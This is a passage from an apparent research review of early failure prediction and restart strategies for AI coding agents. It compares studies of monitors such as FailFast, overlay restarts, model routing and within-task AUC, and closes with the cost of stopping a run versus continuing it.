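A cold restart, which begins the task again with nothing carried over, removes the faulty reasoning from the agent's context, but it also discards any useful work. Wang and colleagues built RestartSmart to keep some of that work. The obvious method is to give the new run a written summary of the old one. They rejected this because they noticed that long summaries anchored the agent to the earlier reasoning, including its mistakes. They offer this as an observation and give no figures for it. RestartSmart carries over only the code edits:

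1. After the alarm, it lets the old run continue until the next edit and then until five steps pass without another. If there is no further edit, it uses the most recent earlier one.
2. It saves the changes to files that existed when the task began. It leaves out files that the agent created.
3. It starts a new run with the same policy model, a clean copy of the code, a full step limit and none of the old conversation.
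4. It gives the agent a command that can show, apply or remove the saved edits. They are not applied at the start.

Wang and colleagues call the saved edits an *overlay*. In the agent's instructions, they say that the edits may be correct, incomplete or wrong, and ask the agent to reproduce the bug before applying them.

In the duration example, the old run may have corrected the pattern in the durations file before the alarm. The new agent can apply that edit, see that the Python function now works but the command-line tool still returns 60, and fix the second file. But if the old agent had moved the pattern into a new shared file, the overlay would contain the lines that import that file but not the file itself, and the new agent would have to recreate it.

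With Qwen3.6-27B and the 25% false-positive budget, FailFast stops about 16.0 good runs and 22.8 failing ones in every 100. The effect of each kind of restart follows from these counts:

| Per 100 runs | Cold restart | Restart with overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs lost | 27.5% of 16.0 = 4.4 | 8.8% of 16.0 = 1.4 |
| Failing runs recovered | 20.2% of 22.8 = 4.6 | 28.9% of 22.8 = 6.6 |
| Net change in tasks solved | +0.2 | +5.2 |
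| Tasks solved | 66.8 | 71.8 |

The cold restart recovers almost exactly as many runs as it loses. The overlay does better by 5.0 runs, 3.0 from losing fewer good runs and 2.0 from recovering more bad ones. So it helps mainly by limiting the damage from false alarms, probably because the edits from a good run often contain much of a correct fix.

Waiting for the edits to settle matters for the same reason. When RestartSmart saved the edits as soon as the alarm fired, it lost 18.8% of the good runs instead of 8.8%, because some of the saved edits were fragments of an unfinished change. At the 10% budget, waiting added only 0.2 points to the share of tasks solved. Waiting also lets the first attempt run longer, which accounts for part of the overlay's advantage over a cold restart.

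The next table gives the gain in percentage points and the extra tokens for each policy model. The token figures are net of what FailFast saves by stopping the old run early. For this experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a separate verifier on each model's own runs.

| Policy model and budget | Cold restart: gain | Cold restart: extra tokens | Overlay: gain | Overlay: extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
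| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | +2.6 | 12.1% | +4.0 | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | +1.6 | 12.1% | +3.8 | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | +0.6 | 17.8% | +3.2 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | +0.2 | 18.2% | +5.2 | 43.8% |
| Gemma4-31B, 10% | +1.8 | 7.2% | +3.0 | 20.5% |
| Gemma4-31B, 25% | +1.4 | 9.8% | +3.0 | 36.9% |

The overlay solved more tasks than the plain agent in every row, and all six gains are statistically significant. Its lead over the cold restart is significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models combined, but not for either of the other two models alone. For those two, the cold restart gained more points per extra token. With Qwen3.5-9B at the 10% budget, it gained about 2.1 points for each extra 10% of tokens, compared with 1.1 for the overlay. With Qwen3.6-27B, the cold restart gained 0.3 and the overlay 1.1. A developer with a fixed token budget should therefore test both kinds of restart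 on the model in use.

### Another model or another attempt

If one model fails a task and another solves it, the second model may seem better suited to that task. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, use a toy case to show why this can be a mistake. Suppose model A solves any task with probability 0.7 and model B solves any task with probability 0.6, independently of A. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

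1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88.

This is 18 points better than A alone, although A is the better choice for every task. Running A twice does better still:

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91.

The improvement comes from making a second attempt, and B contributes nothing that another run of A would not.

Shi and Assunção examined seven recent models, each of which had attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. The best model solved 76.8% of the tasks, and 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. This difference of 10 percentage points is called the *oracle gap*, because only an oracle that knew the results in advance could always choose a model that succeeds. Shi and Assunção then simulated models with the same overall abilities as the real ones, on tasks of the same difficulty, but with the models ranked in the same order on every task. Chance alone produced gaps about as large as the real one. The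 models may still have different strengths, but the gap can't be used as evidence for them, as researchers often use it.

A *router* is a program that chooses a model for each new task before any run begins. A router trained to choose using the issue text and each model's identity solved only 0.41 percentage points more tasks than the best single model (95% interval −1.83 to +2.85). Sending every failed task to one fixed second model gained 6.91 points (95% interval 4.67 to 9.15). This policy does not match models to tasks, so the gain comes from the second attempt.

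The 6.91-point gain also depends on the developer knowing exactly which runs failed. At its loosest budget, FailFast caught 68.3% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs. With that recall, the gain would shrink to about 4.7 points, before subtracting any good runs lost to false alarms. Even that may be too high, because the failures a verifier catches may be harder to fix than the ones it misses. In the data on seven models, 45% of failures were on 64 tasks that none of the models solved.

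One run per task can't show how often a model would succeed on a second try. For that, Shi and Assunção used repeated runs by two older Llama models on 522 tasks and divided the variation in results by cause:

| Cause | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | 53% |
| Differences between runs of the same model at the same task | 42% |
| Special strengths of one model on particular tasks | 4.6% |

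The weaker model does have special strengths in this data. Of the tasks on which it beat the stronger model in one half of the runs, it won again on 44% in the other half, compared with the 19% expected by chance. But this happened on only about 15 of the 522 tasks, and choosing a model for each task from its past results gained just 0.09 points on new runs.

The cold restart of Qwen3.6-27B recovered only about a fifth of the failing runs that FailFast had stopped, although the 42% share suggests that trying again should often work. The difference may partly reflect the models, since a newer model could behave more consistently. Shi and Assunção suggest another reason, that alarms mostly pick out hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine tenths of the failures are then on hard tasks. An alarm that responds only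 to difficulty will catch these failures, but a retry will fix only 10% of them. The alarm will miss the failures on easy tasks, where a retry would work 90% of the time.

### Moving from a cheap model to a stronger one

Switching models is more likely to help when the second model is clearly stronger, and starting with a cheap model may still save money. Kim and Yoo (2026), in *Atropos*, tested this with agents that make five or ten attempts at each bug in parallel. At half the step limit, their software merges the attempts into a graph, in which each node is a tool call and each connection shows how often one call followed another. A small neural network predicts from the graph whether the attempts will fail as a group. If so, the software sends the unfinished conversations to a stronger model to continue. Any model can take over because each request already contains the full history.

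The table gives the number of bugs handled successfully and the total cost. The last column is a simple baseline calculated from the published results. It sends randomly chosen bugs to the strong model from the start and the rest to the cheap one, with the split set so that the total cost matches that of switching.

| Agent | Cheap model only | Switch at the midpoint | Strong model only | Random mix at the cost of switching |
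|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFL, 428 bugs | 120, $3 | 171, $69 | 230, $289 | 146 |
| AutoCodeRover, 500 bugs | 111, $130 | 160, $442 | 206, $531 | 185 |
| RepairAgent, 305 bugs | 117, $323 | 146, $1,617 | 185, $2,498 | 157 |

For AutoFL, switching achieved 74% of the strong model's result at 24% of its cost and clearly beat the random mix. For the other two agents, predicting failure and switching at the midpoint did worse than the random mix, which uses no prediction. Kim and Yoo explain that with AutoCodeRover, the strong model often solved the problem in a few steps, so the cheap model's earlier work saved little.

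These results may not apply directly to current coding agents. In the experiments, AutoFL and AutoCodeRover only had to find the faulty code, not repair it. The models were also old; the strong ones were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. RepairAgent's results for the strong model are estimates from a single attempt per bug.

*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) switches models much earlier and does not pass on the conversation. A cheap model works for one to four turns, and then a verifier with 7 billion parameters estimates the chance that the cheap model will solve the task. If the estimate is below a threshold, a stronger model starts again from the issue, because inheriting a weaker model's reasoning can lead it to repeat the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues rejected text summaries for the same reason.

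The possible savings are large. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% of the 500 tasks for $22.60 in total, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for $391.30. Son and colleagues varied the router's threshold, plotted the share of tasks solved against the cost, and measured the area under the curve on a scale that runs from the cheap model's results to the strong model's. The area was 0.780 when the verifier read two turns of DeepSeek's work and 0.627 when it read only the issue.

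This improvement is uncertain because the test set had only 100 tasks. If those tasks resemble the full benchmark, the strong model solves about eight more of them than the cheap one, and a difference of 0.15 on the scale corresponds to roughly one task. Reading the two turns also did not improve the verifier's predictions. Its AUC was 0.605 with them and 0.620 without. On tasks from SWE-smith with GPT-5-mini as the cheap model, reading the early turns worsened routing, lowering the area from 0.626 to between 0.48 and 0.55. A trained verifier can learn misleading patterns from the extra text, so it lacks the guarantee Son and colleagues prove for an ideal decision rule, which extra information can never hurt.

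## Whether early scores track the run or the difficulty of the task

An agent ran ten times on each of two tasks from the web framework Django. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a score ignores the log and gives each run its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. Its AUC over all 20 runs is 0.90, for the same reason as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard task. Within either task, all runs get the same score, so the AUC is 0.50.

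An alarm based on this score would also look accurate. Stopping every run on django-10973, without using any information from the steps, would catch nine of the ten failing runs and stop only one of the ten successful ones. Its recall would be 90% at a false-positive rate of 10%.

The example comes from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). Two other studies from October and November 2026, one by Srinivasan and colleagues and one by Shi and Assunção, also argue that early failure predictors mostly recognise hard tasks. Wesley Assunção co-wrote all three papers, and two of them analyse the same 67,074 OpenHands runs, so they are less independent than studies by three separate groups.

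### Pooled and within-task AUC

*Pooled AUC* compares successful and failed runs from all tasks together. *Within-task AUC* compares only runs of the same task. If task *u* has *S*ᵤ successful and *F*ᵤ failed runs, and *A*ᵤ is the AUC for that task alone, then

within-task AUC = Σ *S*ᵤ*F*ᵤ*A*ᵤ / Σ *S*ᵤ*F*ᵤ.

A task whose runs all have the same outcome has no pairs, so it is excluded. When a collection contains runs by several policy models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also require both runs in a pair to come from the same model.

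If *w* is the share of all pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUC.

For the two Django tasks, 18 of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure come from the same task, so *w* is 0.18. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so the cross-task AUC is 0.99. With more tasks, *w* shrinks quickly. One of the collections has ten runs of each of 500 tasks, so each run could be paired with at most nine runs of its own task and 4,990 runs of other tasks. In about three fifths of the tasks, all ten runs ended the same way, so there are no same-task pairs. Only 0.07% of all pairs in this collection come from the same task, and the share is even smaller in the other collections.

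Ranking all of those same-task pairs correctly, instead of guessing, would raise a monitor's pooled AUC by only 0.0003. Information about the run itself would also help the monitor rank pairs from different tasks, so it can raise pooled AUC by more than that, but pooled AUC doesn't separate its effect from that of task difficulty.

### Predictors tested on repeated runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using word frequencies and simple measures such as message length, errors and repetition. They compared these predictors with ones that ignore the run. The table shows two of their collections. "Past results" means the failure rate of the same model's other runs on the task.

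| Predictor | SWE-agent, three Llama models: pooled | SWE-agent: within task | OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder: pooled | OpenHands: within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past results | 0.945 | 0.50 | 0.974 | 0.50 |
| Issue text and repository | 0.598 | 0.50 | 0.616 | 0.50 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |

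With the Llama models, the predictors gradually gain some information about the outcome as the run proceeds. With Qwen3-Coder, a much stronger model, twenty turns gave them no information they could use. Giving the Llama predictor the same eight features as the Qwen3-Coder one changed its results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't explain the difference.

A third collection, LiveClawBench, covers 17 models and ten domains. Each task has a domain label and a difficulty label. Those labels alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.826, while predictors that read the run reached 0.73 to 0.75. Selecting a predictor by pooled AUC would therefore favour the labels, even though they can't distinguish two runs of the same task.

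Because these predictors are simple, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors that other groups had built. On the OpenHands runs, EarlyEval had a pooled AUC of up to 0.72 before the agent did anything. Its within-task AUC was 0.45 to 0.52 during the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run, when its pooled AUC reached 0.77. The group also rebuilt Automata, a monitor that represents a run as a sequence of states, from its published description. Their version closely matched the published result on complete runs (0.806 compared with 0.799), but its within-task AUC after one turn was 0.507. They did not test FailFast.

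### Checkpoints that reveal the length of the run

The published version of Automata makes predictions after a fraction of the run, such as the first quarter. That isn't possible on live work, because nobody knows yet how long the run will be. The amount of text also reveals the final length, since the first quarter is 10 turns of a 40-turn run and 25 turns of a 100-turn run. Long runs fail more often, so this gives the predictor a hint about the outcome.

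Automata had an AUC of 0.630 with the checkpoint at 25% of the run, but 0.566 with a similar amount of text and the checkpoint at a fixed number of turns. Final length alone gave an AUC of 0.614, so most of the apparent advantage came from the run's final length, which a live monitor would not have. FailFast avoids this problem by measuring progress against the fixed limit of 100 steps.

A step's position in the run can also be a shortcut, just as length can. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined monitors that try to name the step at which a run became certain to fail. A rule that always names the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time because of how people had labelled the data. On failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

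### Probes of hidden states

A policy model's hidden states might contain information about the run that is not in the log. Ruan and colleagues predicted failure from these states after a single round, and adding features of the agent's behaviour did not improve the predictions. But after one round the model's context contains little besides the task, so their classifiers may have been detecting task difficulty.

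Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether a model's early hidden states distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. They used coding runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which include ten runs of each SWE-bench Verified task by each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Laguna-XS.2. They replayed the exact tokens and trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, on the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. The repository could be identified almost perfectly from the same hidden states. The method also worked in a control where the group deliberately added the outcome to the data, so a faulty probe does not explain the result.

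This result limits how large an early signal could be but does not rule one out. For Laguna, the experiment could reliably detect a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or more, so it could easily have missed a value of 0.53. The group also left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, found independently of the North Carolina group. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that uses a solution's first four tokens to predict whether it will be correct. The pooled AUC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84, but the within-problem AUC, measured on 22 problems with 256 solutions each, was 0.496, which is about chance.

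A probe trained to find differences between solutions to the same problem did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the early signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of them, the failed solutions were a quarter to a sixth as long as the correct ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Bulut therefore found some early signal about individual attempts, but it was concentrated in an unusual kind of failure.

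### An adapted FailFast monitor

Srinivasan and colleagues came closest to testing FailFast itself. Their 147,002 runs cover four combinations of policy model and scaffold. They made their main predictions when the log reached 20,000 tokens, counting each message once. The largest collection has 67,074 OpenHands runs. Of the agents in it that were still working at 20,000 tokens, 88% had run a test and 33% had edited code.

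Adding counts of the agent's actions to features of the issue raised the pooled AUC from 0.57 to 0.61, but the AUC within tasks stayed at 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings. This matters for interpreting FailFast because the early steps improved predictions, apparently by revealing more about the task. For example, an agent may find a tangled codebase and a confusing error message in every run at a hard task, including the run that eventually succeeds.

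The group then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor modelled on FailFast. It took the issue and the latest messages as input and was trained on pairs of successful and failed runs from the same task. They used 32,406 runs of 2,946 tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues had 350 tasks for training. The within-task AUC was 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). It was no higher on tasks that the agent usually solved, where one might expect failures to come from avoidable early mistakes.

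The adapted monitor still differs from FailFast. It had no labels for the fraction of tests that pass at each step, which had increased FailFast's recall when false alarms had to be rare. It also made a single prediction per run, whereas FailFast checks every step from step 20 until the end. Its training looks unsuccessful too. Its log loss on the three groups of held-out tasks was between 0.88 and 1.79, worse than the 0.693 it would have had by always predicting a 50% chance, so it made many confident mistakes. It may have memorised its training runs. These problems weaken the evidence from the neural monitor, although the group also found no signal within tasks using simpler models.

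### Seven models with one run each

Shi and Assunção used the same benchmark and scaffold as FailFast. Their data cover seven models, with only one run per model on each task, so two runs of the same task always come from different models. A predictor can therefore do well at comparing runs of the same task by recognising the weaker model, perhaps from its writing style.

They tested this by dividing the same-task pairs into two groups. In a *consistent* pair, the model that is weaker overall failed and the stronger one succeeded. In an *upset*, the reverse happened. A predictor that tracks the run should rank the pairs in both groups better than chance. The results below are for runs still active at step 20. "Difficulty" is the share of 16 other models that failed the task.

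| Score | Pooled | Same task, all pairs | Consistent pairs | Upsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Name of the model | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| All steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The predictors had a same-task AUC of about 0.61, but they seem to have achieved it partly by recognising the model rather than judging the run, since they did worse than chance on upsets. Shi and Assunção also added the predictors' scores to task difficulty and model identity, using predictions made after 10, 20 or 40 steps. In all 18 versions they tested, the improvement in pooled AUC was statistically equivalent to zero. A separate test within tasks also found no benefit.

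These predictors copy FailFast's eight-step window but don't include the issue text. Most use word frequencies, but four are fine-tuned models with 0.6 billion parameters. Without the issue, a predictor may miss that an orderly series of edits is solving the wrong problem. The study therefore gives good evidence that general signs of trouble in the log add little, but weaker evidence about a monitor that can compare the work with the issue.

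### FailFast's input ablation

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. FailFast's ranking loss compares runs of the same task, and its test-progress labels describe the state of the code in each run. FailFast also ignores the first 20 steps, where the other studies found the least information. The table gives more results for the share of failing runs it catches when trained without the recent steps or without the issue.

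| Policy model and false-positive budget | Full input | No recent steps | No issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 5% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 15% | 62.2% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 69.1% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 5% | 30.5% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 15% | 58.1% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 68.3% | 56.3% | 65.3% |

Recall usually falls sharply without the recent steps, so Wang and colleagues conclude that FailFast depends on the agent's behaviour and not only on the task description.

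These numbers don't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. Like the 90% recall in the Django example, each percentage combines 500 runs of 100 different tasks. Recent steps can raise the percentage by showing that a task is hard, as they raised the pooled AUC in Srinivasan and colleagues' data. Training FailFast on same-task pairs doesn't rule this out, because it also learns from the final results of runs on all tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report a within-task AUC.

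Their cold restarts provide some indirect evidence. If the alarm picks out runs that are going badly, the new runs should succeed more often than the stopped runs would have if they had continued. The two rates should be about the same if the alarm depends only on the task. The following rates are calculated from the published results.

| Policy model and budget | Success rate if the stopped runs had continued | Success rate after a cold restart |
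|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemma4-31B, 10% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma4-31B, 25% | 38% | 41% |

The new runs did better in every row, so the alarms probably contain some information about the run. The amount appears small, especially for Qwen3.6-27B, where the difference is three runs out of 109 at the 10% budget and one out of 194 at the 25% budget. Some of the advantage may also come simply from having more steps left, since a new run has 100 and a run still unfinished after 40 steps has 60.

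### Later steps and weaker agents

The within-task signal grows as the run continues. In the SWE-agent collection, the within-task AUC rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, but more than half the runs had ended by then, so the two figures describe different groups of runs. The AUC also rose among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, and short runs dropping out can't explain that increase.

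Srinivasan and colleagues found that the signal rose more slowly in the OpenHands runs, from chance at 20,000 tokens to 0.52 at 30,000, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. Only 23% of runs were still active at 60,000 tokens, so a monitor that waits that long has few runs left to stop. In the other three settings, the signal was still indistinguishable from chance at 40,000 tokens.

Even a complete run can be hard to judge by simple measures. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the known correct fix overlapped with the agent's final edits. Even with the correct fix, which no live monitor has, the measure's within-task AUC was only 0.62. A correct fix can differ from the reference, and a wrong one can change the same lines.

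Failures by weaker agents are easier to recognise. After ten turns, the within-task AUC was 0.636 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.569 for the one with 405 billion. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, more capable models generally had lower AUCs (a correlation of −0.66). The weakest model reached 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The figures for individual models are rough because the 17 models have only 1,000 same-task pairs between them. A weak agent may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a broken command, while a strong agent may fail by making a reasonable but wrong assumption about the bug.

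Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for an early signal with a fairly strong agent in *Before the Rollout Ends*. They stopped eight runs of the same task after 20 steps, chose one to continue, and recorded how often the chosen run succeeded. Because all eight runs had the same task and policy model, recognising hard tasks or weak models couldn't help choose between them.

| Method of choosing after 20 steps | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.6-27B |
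|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Trained OpenHands critic | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| Language model with criteria written for the task | 64.8% | 68.6% |

The trained critic did no better than chance, which agrees with the three critical studies. But a general language model that compared the eight runs using task-specific criteria gained 6.2 and 4.1 points. The standard error of a success rate over 500 tasks is at most 2.2 points, so the first gain is unlikely to be due to chance and the second is less certain. On some tasks, at least one run had already submitted its patch by step 20, which makes the choice easier. The language model also had advice drawn from other SWE-bench tasks with known results, often from the same repository.

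Qwen3.6-27B is also FailFast's main policy model, and both experiments used the mini-swe-agent scaffold. So some information about the run is probably available when FailFast begins its checks. But Yao and colleagues found it by comparing several runs, and FailFast has only one run to judge.

### A test that could settle the question

Wang and colleagues could test FailFast with the 11 runs of each task they already have. For each task with both successes and failures, they could compare FailFast's scores for the successful and failed runs at the same step, such as step 20, 30 or 40, using only runs still active at that step. A version of FailFast given only the issue and the number of steps would serve as a control.

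Their 100 test tasks are probably too few. In the Qwen3.6-35B and Laguna data, 35% to 41% of tasks had mixed outcomes, so about 40 of the 100 would be usable. Extrapolation from the precision of the Laguna experiment suggests that 40 tasks would be enough to detect a within-task AUC of about 0.60 but not 0.55. If they trained five versions, each with a different fifth of the tasks held out, they could score all 500 tasks and detect an AUC of about 0.55.

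A within-task AUC clearly above 0.5, and above the control, would show that FailFast detects bad runs. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that its recall comes mainly from task difficulty. It would not show whether a better monitor could do more, because the outcome of a run may still be undecided at step 20. Suppose one run has a 60% chance of success at that point and another has a 40% chance. When exactly one of them succeeds, it is the first run in 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of cases, so even a monitor that estimated both chances exactly would rank the two runs wrongly in the other 31%.

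To find out how much a monitor could detect at step 20, Wang and colleagues could save each run at that step and let the agent continue from there ten times. If some saved runs of the same task succeeded much more often than others, a monitor could in principle learn to distinguish them. If they all succeeded about equally often, no monitor could distinguish them at that step.

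## When stopping a run saves more than it costs

A monitor that detects failing runs can still waste money, because stopping a run gives up its remaining chance of success and any replacement run costs money.

### The condition for a restart

Suppose a developer allows *B* tokens for a task and the agent has used *b* of them. If the run continues, it has *B* − *b* tokens left and keeps what it has found so far. A cold restart has the same number of tokens but begins with nothing. The restart improves the chance of solving the task only if

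*R*(*B* − *b*) > *V*,

where *V* is the chance that the current run succeeds if it continues, and *R*(*B* − *b*) is the chance that a new run succeeds within the remaining tokens. A low *V* is not enough. If the current run has a 5% chance and the task is so hard that a new run would have 3%, restarting makes things worse.

*Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) studies restarts for programs that always reach the right answer but take a random amount of time. If some runs take extremely long, cutting them off and starting again can greatly reduce the average time. A coding agent, however, can submit a wrong answer and usually has a fixed budget.

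*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that with a fixed budget, whether to continue or restart a run depends on how the chance of finding a fix changes during the run. Suppose an agent has 60 steps. On one task, it has a 40% chance of finding the fix in the first 20 steps and, if it hasn't found it, a 10% chance in each later block of 20. After 20 steps without a fix, continuing succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and restarting with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. On another task, the agent has to read a lot of code first, so the chance is 10% in the first block and 40% in each later one. Continuing then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and restarting still with 0.46. A developer who knows only that 20 steps have passed without a fix can't tell which case applies.

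Jain and Vedam saw both patterns in a small experiment on seven issues from the mathematics library SymPy, with five runs per issue and 30 model calls per run. Restarting every unsolved run after 16 calls raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 points but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 42.3 points, because many of DeepSeek's fixes came after call 16. Luna's gain came from a single failed run, and across all 19 issues they eventually tested with Luna, the change was −0.2 points.

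### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

Jain and Vedam also derive what an alarm followed by a cold restart gains. Let *q* be the share of runs that would succeed if they continued, τ the alarm's recall, φ its false-positive rate, and *p* the chance that a new run succeeds within the remaining budget. The change in the success rate is

(1 − *q*)τ*p* − *q*φ(1 − *p*).

As in the formula of Vasudev and colleagues, the first term counts recoveries and the second counts disruptions. With *q* = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the alarm classifies 90% of runs correctly, and the change is 0.5*p* − 0.05. This is a loss of 5 percentage points if new runs never succeed and a gain of 35 percentage points if they succeed 80% of the time.

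The break-even value of *p* is the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded, or one minus the alarm's precision. For FailFast on Qwen3.6-27B, this is about 24% at the 5% false-positive budget. At the 25% budget it is about 41%, almost the same as the success rate of the cold restarts, which is why they gained so little. *p* has to be measured on the tasks that set off alarms, because if those are mostly hard tasks, the agent's average success rate is much too high an estimate.

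### Stopping at 20,000 tokens

Srinivasan and colleagues tested cold restarts under a shared token cap. In their main case, the cap is 75,000 tokens and the controller decides whether to restart at 20,000, so a new run has 55,000 left. If the new run needs 50,000 tokens to solve the task, it succeeds and the total is 70,000. If it needs 60,000, it reaches the cap after 55,000 and the task remains unsolved. That run would have solved the task if it had gone first.

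In symbols, let *L* be the length of the new run, and let *Y* be 1 if it solves the task when it has enough tokens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

success = *Y* if *L* ≤ *B* − *b*, and 0 otherwise;

cost = *b* + min(*L*, *B* − *b*).

Srinivasan and colleagues applied these rules to recorded runs. They treated each run in turn as the original. If the policy stopped it, they replaced it with each of the other runs at the same task and averaged the results. The learned policy stopped runs that scored low on a simple model based on features of the issue and counts of the agent's actions. The random policy stopped the same share of runs, chosen at random. The table shows the share of tasks solved when each policy stopped half of the runs still active at 20,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from the published differences.

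| Scaffold and policy model | Continue | Learned restarts | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing solved 4.6 to 8 points more than the learned restarts. With SWE-agent, it also used fewer tokens, averaging 68,100 per task compared with 69,930 for the learned restarts.

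The group repeated the comparison with seven thresholds and four caps, which gives 224 combinations of setting, cap, threshold and restart policy. In 216 of them, continuing had a higher solve rate or used fewer tokens, and was no worse on the other measure. Continuing and restarting tied exactly in seven. In the remaining one, restarting raised the solve rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run.

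The total of 216 makes the evidence look broader than it is. Half of the combinations have caps of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which leave a new run only 10,000 or 30,000. Between 91% and 100% of the recorded runs were longer than that, so restarts had almost no chance of succeeding. At the two larger caps, continuing won 111 of 112 comparisons, but this was also likely from the start, because the score did not distinguish good runs from bad ones at the same task. Each replacement was therefore a similar run with fewer tokens. The replay measures how much is lost by restarting without useful information about the run. A monitor with such information could do better.

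### Choosing tasks and choosing runs

Learned restarts beat random ones in two of the four settings, by up to 1.98 points, although the score carried almost no information about individual runs. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at an easy task and ten at a hard one:

| | Success if continued | Success after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 70% |
| Hard task | 10% | 5% |

Continuing every run gives ten successes. A random policy that stops five runs on each task loses 5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 of them. A policy that stops all ten runs on the hard task loses only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. It beats the random policy by 0.75 successes in 20 runs, or 3.75 percentage points, without distinguishing between runs on the same task, but it still gives fewer successes than continuing every run.

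Srinivasan and colleagues separate this effect from real detection of bad runs. For each run *i*, let *D*ᵢ be the learned policy's probability of stopping it minus the random policy's. Let *v*ᵢ be the average success of its possible replacements minus the success of the original run. For task *t*, with *n*ₜ runs still active at the decision point, *D̄*ₜ and *v̄*ₜ are the averages over those runs. With *N* runs in total, the learned policy's advantage over the random one is

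Σₜ (*n*ₜ/*N*) *D̄*ₜ *v̄*ₜ + (1/*N*) Σₜ Σᵢ (*D*ᵢ − *D̄*ₜ)(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*ₜ).

The first part is the gain from stopping runs at the right tasks, and the second is the gain from stopping the right runs within a task. In the example, the first part is 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.20) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.0375, and the second is zero. The actual results, in percentage points, were:

| Scaffold and policy model | Total | Choice of task | Choice of run |
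|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | −0.46 | −0.49 | +0.04 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | +1.98 | +1.75 | +0.24 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | +0.77 | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | −0.66 | −0.70 | +0.04 |

The choice of task accounts for most of the difference in every setting, but it can also hurt. Stopping runs on hard tasks loses few successes, but the new runs rarely succeed either, and in two settings the low success rate of the new runs had the larger effect.

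### Spreading tokens across tasks

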